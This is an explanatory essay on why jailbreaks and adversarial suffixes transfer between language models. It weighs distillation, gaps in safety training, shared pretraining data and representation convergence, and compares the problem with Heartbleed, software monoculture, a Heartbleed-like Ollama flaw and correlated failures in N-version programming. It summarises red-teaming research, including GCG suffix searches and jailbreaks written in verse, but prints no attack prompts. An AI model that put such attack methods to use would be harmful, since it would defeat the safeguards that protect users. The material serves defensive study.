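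In a control experiment, distilling one model into another of the same family, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion-parameter one, barely changed their similarity. Angell and colleagues expected this, because developers often distil small models from a larger one in the same family or train both on the same data. Such models may already be about as similar as their sizes allow.

The experiment is also small. It covers three pairs of open models from 2024, with one training run for each and a single kind of newly built attack, and GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers. It does not show how much of the transfer between today's closed models comes from distillation.

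In 2023, the researchers who introduced GCG found evidence pointing the same way when they compared suffixes built on different source models. The suffixes with the highest average success rate on a group of closed models came from LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs. The researchers suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs had likewise helped their suffixes work on GPT-3.5, and proposed testing this by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4.

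The Claude result is weaker than it looks because it is an average over several targets. If imitation explains transfer, a model trained on Claude's outputs should be an especially good source of attacks on Claude, but we can't tell from the average whether it was. An attacker also doesn't need an imitation of GPT-3.5 to attack it. In later experiments by Yang and colleagues, suffixes from two of Meta's Llama models worked on GPT-3.5 for about half of the requests.

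How much distillation matters in practice depends on how common it is. Developers built the open models Vicuna and Koala by imitating larger ones. Distillation within a model family is also routine, which may help explain why models from the same developer showed similar weaknesses in the 2025 agent competition. These experiments do not show whether competing companies' closed models have learned from one another.

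### What safety training adds

A student model that acquires its teacher's weaknesses might also acquire its strengths. Meade and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the teacher, because it had resisted nearly all of their adversarial suffixes. They fine-tuned its pretrained base model, which had no chat or safety training, on the chat model's answers to ordinary conversations.

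The student learned to refuse harmful requests but not to withstand attacks. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of the requests in five safety tests, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-β, whose developers had used preference optimization. But when the researchers searched for adversarial suffixes on the student, they found effective ones within the first few steps. The same search was much slower and less successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling.

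This comparison is more informative than most because it holds pretraining constant. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama in two other ways, once on a dataset with a few hundred examples of safe behaviour and once on answers a model wrote while following a short list of principles. Both versions refused most harmful requests, but adversarial suffixes quickly got both to comply. Including Meta's own chat model, the comparison covers four models with the same pretraining text and network design. One is far more robust than the others, and safety training must account for the difference.

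Preference optimization may not be the reason Llama-2-7B-Chat is robust. Meta used a different method from the fine-tuning experiments, but it also had far more resources to spend on safety. A fair test would apply both methods to the same pretrained model with the same amount of safety data. The link between preference optimization and robustness also has exceptions. Suffixes failed to transfer to OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference-based safety training, and later searches with a better objective succeeded on some requests to Llama-2-7B.

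Safety training could also cause transfer. If developers' training data all leave out the same kinds of request, the same prompt could work on all their models. This fits the experiments of Bisconti and colleagues, in which prompts written in verse weakened the safeguards of nearly every model. But OpenAI's models resisted verse much better than they resisted other literary styles, so some gaps seem to depend on what each company's training covered.

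The 2023 GCG researchers similarly observed that most safety training aims to make models withstand tricks that people write by hand, and they suspected that automated attacks like theirs would get past it. If so, an unreadable suffix is another form of request that the models were not trained to handle.

Angell and colleagues argue that such gaps in safety training do not fully explain transfer. The student models in their experiment kept their own refusals and learned nothing about how the teacher refuses, yet attacks transferred better. In their view, jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. The experiment shows that transfer can increase without further sharing of safety data. But both models in each pair had already been through safety training, possibly with the same gaps, and making the student resemble the teacher could simply have made it easier to find prompts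 that exploit those gaps.

### Pretraining text and network design

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed the best-known theory of why image models trained on common data have common weaknesses. In this theory, a feature is any pattern in the data that helps predict the right label. Some features are robust, such as the shape of an animal's ears. Others, such as a faint texture that might be common in pictures of cats, are fragile. They predict the label well on normal pictures, but a tiny alteration can reverse them. Training rewards a network for using both kinds because both improve its accuracy.

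On this account, adversarial examples are a by-product of learning the data well. An attacker who alters the faint texture fools every network that relies on it. Separately trained networks are likely to rely on it because it is a real feature of the data. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks of different designs. It would also explain the transfer Papernot and colleagues saw between networks trained on separate sets of digits, since both sets would contain the same fragile patterns.

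Applying the theory to jailbreaks takes some guesswork. A language model might learn to recognize harmful requests partly by the wording or format that usually accompanies them, which would be a fragile feature in this sense. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied drew attention away from the harmful words. That is compatible with this idea, but it shows only that the refusal signal was easy to disrupt. To support the theory, researchers would have to find the same fragile features in several models and trace them to the training text.

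The evidence that pretraining text causes transfer between language models is mostly circumstantial. Gupta and colleagues point out that modern models all learn from some approximation of the whole internet. The 2023 GCG researchers thought their attack might have worked on Google's and Anthropic's models because those models and the source models learned from similar sources of text, even though they probably differed a good deal in design and training. Both suggestions are reasonable, but neither group varied the text to see whether transfer changed. The Llama comparison above shows that models with identical pretraining can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to adversarial prompts, so later training can hide or reduce any weaknesses that pretraining creates.

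There is even less evidence about network design. All 20 models studied by Angell and colleagues are transformers that produce text one token at a time, so design in this broad sense cannot explain why prompts transfer better between some pairs than others. It might still explain why all the models are vulnerable. A shared design isn't enough for transfer, as the failures between the two sizes of Llama-2 chat model show. Shared data isn't enough either, judging by the linear and quadratic models in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*.

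### Whether capable models become alike anyway

Models might also become similar without sharing particular data or training methods. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. According to the hypothesis, this happens whatever their design, and even if one learns from text and another from pictures, because they all model the same reality. If this is right, transfer should become more common as models improve, and a developer could not avoid it by choosing different data. Angell and colleagues see their results as support for the hypothesis.

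Huh and colleagues' original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The overlap was greater for more capable language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that this trend depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all items at once.

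Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to convergence. Longer vectors produce more accidental similarity when few items are compared. Models with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to choose from, and studies usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, measured how high the score could still get by chance, and counted only what exceeded that level.

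Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected score did not rise systematically as models grew. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items are close together, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that only these local neighbourhoods converge.

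In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the word "local". They examined the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. It describes the structure of the whole collection, whereas a list of neighbours describes only the surroundings of each item. More capable models agreed more on these links too. When the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match, agreement fell and the trend with capability flattened. On their account, models converge on which items belong together, at every scale, but converge much less on exact distances.

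Koepke and colleagues raise a more basic objection. With only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If the collection contains few pictures of cars, for example, the models can match a car to the same ones even if they represent the finer similarities between cars differently. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that the overlap rises with language-model capability but levels off for recent models. In their view, the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ on the details.

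The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because it mainly concerns models trained on different kinds of data. Pairs trained on the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their agreement as the collection grew. But the hypothesis is also hardest to test on such pairs. Two language models may represent text similarly because they are converging on the structure of the world, or because they were trained on the same web pages.

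The debate also affects how to interpret the similarity score of Angell and colleagues. They measured neighbour overlap, the kind of similarity that survived the correction, at a fixed depth rather than selecting the best match from many pairs of layers. However, they compared the nearest 100 of 10,000 prompts, or 1%, almost the same proportion as ten of 1,024. If Koepke and colleagues are right about that proportion, the score mostly reflects agreement on broad topics. It is then a little surprising that the score predicts transfer at all, and a finer measure might predict it better or worse.

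### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The three main explanations overlap, and more than one may be correct, but they make different predictions. The table lists these predictions and an experiment to test each one.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features learned from common data | Models with similar pretraining text have the same weaknesses, even with different safety training | Change the pretraining text and keep design and safety training fixed |
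| Converging representations | Transfer increases with capability, even between models with little training data in common | Compare small and large pairs whose training data do not overlap |
| The same gaps in safety training | Models fail on the forms of request that their safety training left out | Add a missing form to one model's safety training and see whether attacks in that form stop transferring to it |

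The last experiment is the easiest because it requires only fine-tuning. A developer could train one of two similar models to refuse harmful requests written in verse, then test both models on requests in other styles. If the trained model resisted verse but still complied with harmful requests in other styles, that would support the gap explanation. If it also became more resistant to the other styles, the weakness would lie in something more general than the missing examples.

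Testing the role of pretraining text is much harder. Researchers would need to train equally capable models on texts that differ in kind, because two random halves of the web would contain the same patterns, just as the separate sets of digits did. They could try this with small models, but the results might not apply to larger ones, since Angell and colleagues found the clearest relation between similarity and transfer in their largest models.

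Any of these experiments would also have to separate the effect of shared weaknesses from the effect of strong prompts. If the prompts are strong against almost every model, like most of those that Zhang and colleagues selected, a change in pretraining or safety training could remove a weakness the two models share without changing the transfer rate. Suffixes built on a single source model would be more sensitive to such a change, but researchers would need many of them because they vary so much from one search to the next.

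## Heartbleed and the case against software monoculture

When two ordinary programs have the same flaw, engineers can usually find out why by reading the code of both, without an experiment. Sometimes the same faulty lines appear in each, as they did with Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in April 2014. Researchers measured Heartbleed's spread and repair in unusual detail.

### A missing length check

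OpenSSL is a free encryption library that programmers include in their own products instead of writing encryption code themselves. Web servers, mail servers and many other programs use it for TLS, the protocol that protects HTTPS websites. In March 2012, OpenSSL's developers released a version with a feature called heartbeat, which lets the computer at either end of a connection check that the other is still there.

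In the check, one computer sends a short piece of data and a number stating its length. The other stores the message in memory, copies out the stated number of bytes, and sends them back. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that OpenSSL mistakenly never compared the stated length with the amount of data that had arrived.

Suppose someone sends one byte but states a length of 60,000. A faulty server copies that byte and the next 59,999 bytes of its memory and returns them. The length field is two bytes long, so a single request could extract up to about 64 kilobytes ($2^{16}$ bytes). The leaked data could include passwords, other users' data or the private key a website uses to prove its identity.

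The fix was a check that discards the message if its stated length is greater than its real length. Other encryption libraries, such as GnuTLS, either already had such a check or did not support heartbeat. The mistake was therefore in OpenSSL's code, not in the heartbeat standard. Every program that linked an affected version had the same defect, no matter who had written the rest of it.

### How many sites had the flaw, and how fast they fixed it

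Nobody had counted the sites using heartbeat before the announcement, and many large ones fixed the flaw within hours, so Durumeric and colleagues calculated a range for the million most popular websites. For the upper limit, they used data from two days after the announcement, when 60% of the HTTPS sites among them supported heartbeat and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. For the lower limit, they used an earlier survey in which 32.6% of sites supported newer versions of TLS that OpenSSL had added along with heartbeat, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software.

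$$0.326\times 0.727\approx 24\%\qquad\qquad 0.60\times 0.91\approx 55\%$$

Between 24% and 55% of popular HTTPS sites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. The researchers also identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, among them printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash register system for pizza shops.

The largest sites reacted quickly. After 22 hours, only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none of the top 500 were. But 11% of HTTPS sites in the top million still had the flaw at that point, as did an estimated two million HTTPS servers across the internet. Patching nearly stopped after two weeks, and in early June, almost two months after the announcement, 3% of the HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable. The researchers' scanner sometimes recorded a vulnerable server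 as safe, so the true figures were probably a little higher.

Installing the new version stopped the leak but could not undo earlier leaks. A site whose private key might have escaped also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that links a key to the site's name. Among sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, although 73% of vulnerable servers were patched in that time. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the old private key and so gained no protection. These figures cover only the slower sites, and more careful operators had probably patched their servers and replaced their certificates before the scans began.

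Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether notifying server operators directly would increase patching. They looked up contact addresses for the remaining vulnerable servers, leaving out devices that their owners probably could not update, and divided the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group at once and the second nine days later. Just before the second mailing, 39.5% of the first group had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second, a relative increase of 47%. The size of the effect was surprising because the flaw had already been in the news around the world. Several operators replied that they had already tried to fix the flaw but had missed some servers or did not control them.

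The researchers also searched recorded traffic from four networks and found no attacks from before the announcement. The first came less than 22 hours after it. By the end of April there had been attempts from 692 sources, though many of these came from services that test sites for the flaw. The recordings cover only certain months and a small part of the internet, so they cannot rule out earlier attacks on selected targets. According to eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later* (2015), a later breach using the flaw forced Canada's tax agency to close its online filing service and extend the tax deadline.

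### Two discoveries in twelve days

The flaw had been in released software for two years when two teams found it independently within twelve days. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it on 21 March 2014. Google fixed its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. A day later, the security company Codenomicon found the flaw and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. Once the OpenSSL team knew of both discoveries, it decided to release the repaired version, and the flaw became public that day.

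Some companies learned of the flaw before it became public. According to the timeline compiled by Durumeric and colleagues, CloudFlare, which handles traffic for many websites, had fixed its systems by 31 March, and Akamai, which does similar work, followed on 4 April. Facebook also knew early. Several developers of Linux systems, including Red Hat and Debian, had less than a day's notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw when it became public. Yahoo was still vulnerable 22 hours later.

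Durumeric and colleagues blame some of the delay in patching on this hasty and poorly coordinated process. One team maintained the code, so it was clear who had to write the fix. Deciding who else to warn was harder, because the library had so many users and each warning made a leak more likely. The second discovery shows that secrecy would not have protected users for long.

### The argument against monoculture

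By then, security researchers had been debating for more than a decade whether it is dangerous for so many computers to run the same code. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for this, in 1997. The best-known statement of the argument is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report about Microsoft. Windows then accounted for about 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the report, but it states that the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

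Geer and colleagues argue that an attack threatens a whole society either when its target is unique and indispensable, such as an emergency call centre, or when it spreads from one machine to the next. Societies can guard a few unique targets closely, but not millions of home and office computers. Worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had recently spread quickly through Windows machines because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaw.

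Backup systems don't help much against such an attack. If a power supply fails by chance, a second one of the same type will probably still work, whereas a worm that can infect one computer can infect an identical spare. Geer and colleagues therefore recommend using different kinds of system, so that no single attack can disable them all.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) separates the risk into two parts. Popular products attract more attackers, and infections spread faster among them. A simple model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, describes the second part. If an infected computer attacks $n$ others at random before someone cleans it, and a share $p$ of all computers have the flaw, the average number of new infections early in an outbreak is

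$$R=np$$

The outbreak grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With $n=5$ and a single operating system, $R=5$. Two equally popular systems with different flaws would lower it to 2.5, so the worm would still spread, but to at most half the computers. Ten such systems would lower it to 0.5 and stop the outbreak. But a fast worm that attacks 1,000 computers would still spread with $R=100$, although diversity would limit how many computers it could infect.

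A server that leaked its memory did not go on to attack others, so Heartbleed did not spread this way. It fits the argument about popularity better, because anyone who learned one simple technique could use it against a large share of the world's secure websites.

### What the critics replied

Some critics accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could do much about it. Bradner (2004) calculated that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a given flaw. He thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three systems to choose from, which made the warnings "accurate but irrelevant".

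Others objected to the cost of diversity. In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange between Dan Geer and Dave Aucsmith, Aucsmith compares a company's computers to an airline's fleet. He argues that an airline standardizes to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design fault grounds one of them. Geer answers that monocultures have hidden costs too. Identical computers need constant maintenance, he says, just as a field with a single crop needs more and more fertilizer and pesticide. Businesses mostly sided with Aucsmith. Three years after *CyberInsecurity*, Windows still had 97% of the desktop market, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

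Bruce Schneier, who wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six co-authors, later found fault with its analysis. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argues that experts can make one shared system safer than less skilled staff could make two. He also considers two systems little better than one, because crops and wild species owe their resilience to hundreds or millions of variants. He adds that a mixed network may even be less safe, because its security depends mainly on its weakest part.

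Whether this last point holds depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can currently use. If an organization runs one system, there is a 10% chance that an attacker can get in, and the same attack then works on every machine. If it runs three, and their flaws are independent, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{at least one has a flaw})=1-0.9^3=27.1\%$$

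$$P(\text{all three have a flaw})=0.1^3=0.1\%$$

An organization that keeps the same secrets on every machine should worry about the first number, since one break-in is enough to expose them. The second matters more to a country that wants some of its computers to keep working during an attack, which is the risk that concerned Geer and colleagues. The calculation also assumes independence, which is not guaranteed even when separate teams write the programs.

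Schneier's case for one well-guarded system holds only if somebody guards it. OpenSSL was critical to most secure websites, yet it received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have found the Heartbleed flaw. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation started a fund that paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Careful review is more worthwhile for a common component because every user benefits from it, but each user can leave the work to someone else.

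Developers of the OpenBSD operating system responded to Heartbleed by creating an alternative library, LibreSSL. They started from a copy of OpenSSL, so any undiscovered flaw in the copied code was at first present in both libraries. Having two separate products therefore doesn't guarantee that their flaws are different.

### Different defences for different attacks

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, argue that the debate treated attacks as all alike. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they conclude that a monoculture makes sense if it comes with automatic ways of making each copy different. They had developed the argument in a 2008 workshop report for the US Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, when the Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers.

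| Type of attack | What it exploits | With identical systems | With different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Experts can prepare one careful setup for everyone | There are more setups to get wrong |
| Technology | Errors in the design or code of the software | One attack works on every machine | One attack works on only some machines |
| Trust | Machines that accept instructions from others on their network | There are fewer different flaws through which to enter | Attackers can enter through the weakest machine |

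Heartbleed belongs in the second row, where monoculture does the most harm. Birman and Schneider nevertheless advised the Air Force to go ahead, because the workshop's participants believed that configuration mistakes caused most successful attacks. This was an informed guess, since nobody had given them data on how common each type of attack was. They also expected attackers to switch to software flaws once configuration mistakes became rare, so the advice was sound only if other defences followed.

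They add that a successful standard is itself a form of monoculture. If a web standard requires every browser to do something unsafe, browsers from different companies will all do it, even if they share no code. Changing how each browser implements the standard doesn't solve the problem.

### Making every copy different

They proposed automated diversity as a compromise. Everyone installs the same program, but each computer randomly changes some of the program's internal details without affecting what it is meant to do. The most common method randomizes where the program's code and data sit in memory. Many attacks take control of a program by making it jump to a known address, and if the code is somewhere else, the program usually crashes instead.

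Suppose there are $N$ equally likely layouts and an attack works on only one of them. If $M$ computers have independently chosen layouts, a single attempt on each will succeed on about $M/N$ of them. With 256 layouts and a million computers, the attack succeeds on about 3,900, compared with a million if every copy were identical. An attacker who can keep trying will succeed on more, so restarting a program automatically after each crash reduces the protection.

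Microsoft announced in 2006 that it would randomize Windows Vista in this way, and Geer, who had lost his job after *CyberInsecurity*, felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Microsoft remained the only major supplier of desktop systems, but its customers gained some benefits of diversity without managing several operating systems.

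Birman and Schneider's workshop report explains the method's limits. It protects only with a certain probability, and it turns a break-in into a crash, which may be nearly as bad for a system that must keep running. Researchers have broken some versions of it. It also makes software harder to debug, because an error may look different on each machine.

Randomizing addresses would have done little against Heartbleed. The attacker didn't need to know where anything was stored, because the server located the message and then copied whatever came after it in memory. A different layout might have changed what leaked, but the server would still have failed to check the message's claimed length against its actual length.

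### The same kind of flaw in AI software

Language models also depend on ordinary software to load their parameters, receive users' prompts and return the answers. Many organizations use the same few programs for this, and these programs can have the same kinds of flaws as any other software.

In May 2026, a security company announced a flaw closely resembling Heartbleed in Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computers. A model file contains blocks of parameters and states the size of each. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, versions before 0.17.1 could accept a stated size larger than the file itself. The program would then read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory, which might contain other users' conversations or passwords for other services. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama*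 (2026) reports that the repair was to compare the stated size with the real one, as in OpenSSL twelve years earlier.

Cyera, which discovered the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. The estimate does not measure how many were successfully attacked, and Cyera sells data security products. Cyera reports that Ollama accepts connections from other computers by default, but the entry reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-7482* gives a default address that only the same machine can reach. If that entry is right, many of the exposed servers were reachable because somebody had changed the settings.

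Flaws can spread through copied code as well as through shared libraries. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how developers of several programs for running models copied code from one another, sometimes line for line, including an unsafe way of receiving data. The programs used Python's pickle format, in which incoming data can contain instructions that the receiving computer will carry out. The affected programs included software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the problem to Meta's framework for its Llama models.

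A flaw that has been copied between projects is harder to repair than one in a shared library. The OpenSSL team fixed Heartbleed with a single patch that everyone could install, but each project that had copied the unsafe code had to find and fix it separately. DigiconAsia listed different fixes for Nvidia's and Meta's products and reported that an older part of vLLM was still vulnerable.

None of these flaws is a jailbreak, even though they affect AI systems. The Ollama flaw was in the program that loads the model, so it would have leaked the same kinds of data whether the model was a Llama or a Qwen and however firmly it refused harmful requests. Installing version 0.17.1 closes the leak but doesn't change the model's parameters, so a prompt that could jailbreak the model before the update can still do so afterwards. To remove that weakness, an organization has to retrain or replace the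 model, or put a filter around it.

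## Correlated failure without shared code, and how far the comparison fits

Heartbleed affected so many products because they all ran the same faulty code. Programs written independently can also fail on the same inputs. Engineers studied this in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. Their findings offer another way to think about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

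### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Engineers were already relying on similar designs. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

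In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

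They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Let $p_i$ be the share of tests that program $i$ failed. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is

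$$P=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

which subtracts the chance that no program fails and the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates in the experiment, this predicts about 127 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed on any of the same tests.

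The students had made similar mistakes. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one student remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points form a straight line. The researchers thought the specification was not to blame, and suggested that some parts of any problem may be harder than others. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult.

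The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misrepresenting the experiment. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments gave similar results.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. The specification required the smallest circle that encloses three points. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute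 the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different coding tools and each had failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why this happens. They imagined picking a program at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that this program fails on input $x$. It is high for inputs that confuse many programmers and near zero for easy ones.

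For an input $X$ drawn at random, the probability that one program fails is the average of $\theta$:

$$P(\text{one fails})=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]$$

Now pick two programs separately. On any particular input $x$ they fail independently, because neither programmer influenced the other, so the probability that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

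The last step uses the definition of variance as the average of the square minus the square of the average. If failures were independent over the whole range of inputs, the probability would be $\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2$ alone. Variance is never negative, so the true probability is at least this high. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two are equal only if $\theta$ is the same for every input that can occur, meaning that all these inputs are equally hard.

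Dividing by the probability that one program fails shows how likely the second is to fail once the first has:

$$P(\text{second fails}\mid\text{first failed})=\mathbb{E}[\theta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathbb{E}[\theta]}$$

The first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. The second program is also more likely to fail on hard inputs, even though the first failure does not cause the second.

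Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended this to programs built by different methods. Inputs that are hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own function, $\theta_A$ or $\theta_B$. The probability that both programs fail is then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

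The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have difficulty with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but they expect different methods to have somewhat different weaknesses.

### A worked example with prompts

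The same calculation applies to language models if a failure means that a prompt jailbreaks the model. Take a set of prompts in which 90% are weak, with a 1% chance of jailbreaking a model picked at random, and 10% are strong, with a 50% chance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]=0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.5=0.059$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=0.9\times 0.01^2+0.1\times 0.5^2\approx 0.0251$$

One model fails on 5.9% of the prompts, and two models fail together on 2.5%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on $0.059^2$, or about 0.35%. If a prompt breaks one model, the chance that it also breaks the other is $0.0251/0.059$, or 42.5%.

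Of the prompts that broke the first model, 42.5% would therefore also break the second, compared with 5.9% of the whole set. The rate is higher only because testing on the first model selects strong prompts, which make up 85% of those that break it. The result looks like transfer even though nobody adapted any prompt to the first model and the two models have no special connection.

A third model can be used to check for a special connection between the first two. In this example, prompts that broke the third model would also break the second 42.5% of the time. If equally strong prompts that broke the first model had a noticeably higher success rate on the second, the first two models would have something further in common.

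The table shows how the result changes if the two developers' models have different weak spots. In every row, each model on its own still fails on 5.9% of the prompts.

| How the models' weaknesses are related | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.35% | 5.9% |
| The same prompts are strong against both | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| Half of the strong prompts are the same | 1.3% | 22.2% |
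| None of the strong prompts are the same | 0.11% | 1.8% |
| Both products use the same copy of one model | 5.9% | 100% |

The last row, which assumes that the model always responds to a prompt in the same way, corresponds to a flaw in a shared library. The fourth row shows the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller allowed for, where a prompt that breaks one model is less likely than average to break the other.

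All these figures are for prompts that arrive at random, as the radar data did. Attackers choose their prompts, and will prefer strong ones. If they use only the strong prompts from the second row, each model fails 50% of the time and both fail together 25% of the time, as expected if failures were independent, because $\theta$ no longer varies. The correlation disappears even though both models fail far more often. A low correlation between two models therefore does not show that they are safe from the same attack.

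The formula also leaves open why some prompts are strong. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the difficulty of an input depends on how people build the systems. If requests in verse succeed because of a gap in safety training, filling the gap would lower their $\theta$. Variation in prompt strength is therefore compatible with every explanation based on common data or training methods. It shows only that two models need not share a component for the same prompts to break them.

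Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the builders do not influence one another. AI developers read the same research, and some train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Both habits can make two models fail together more often than the variance in difficulty predicts.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the largest study of such errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

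| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Agreement if they guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more. But a typical pair with a different company and architecture still agreed about 40% of the time, so these two factors account for only a small part of the agreement above chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they shared neither company nor architecture. Kim and colleagues conclude that models may be making more similar errors as they improve.

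Much of this agreement could arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose each question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and models that get the question wrong choose it 75% of the time, independently of one another, and split their other choices equally between the remaining two wrong answers. Two models that are both wrong will then agree about 59% of the time ($0.75^2+2\times 0.125^2$), almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may prefer them. Better models may also agree more because they no longer make careless mistakes, which leaves only the tempting ones.

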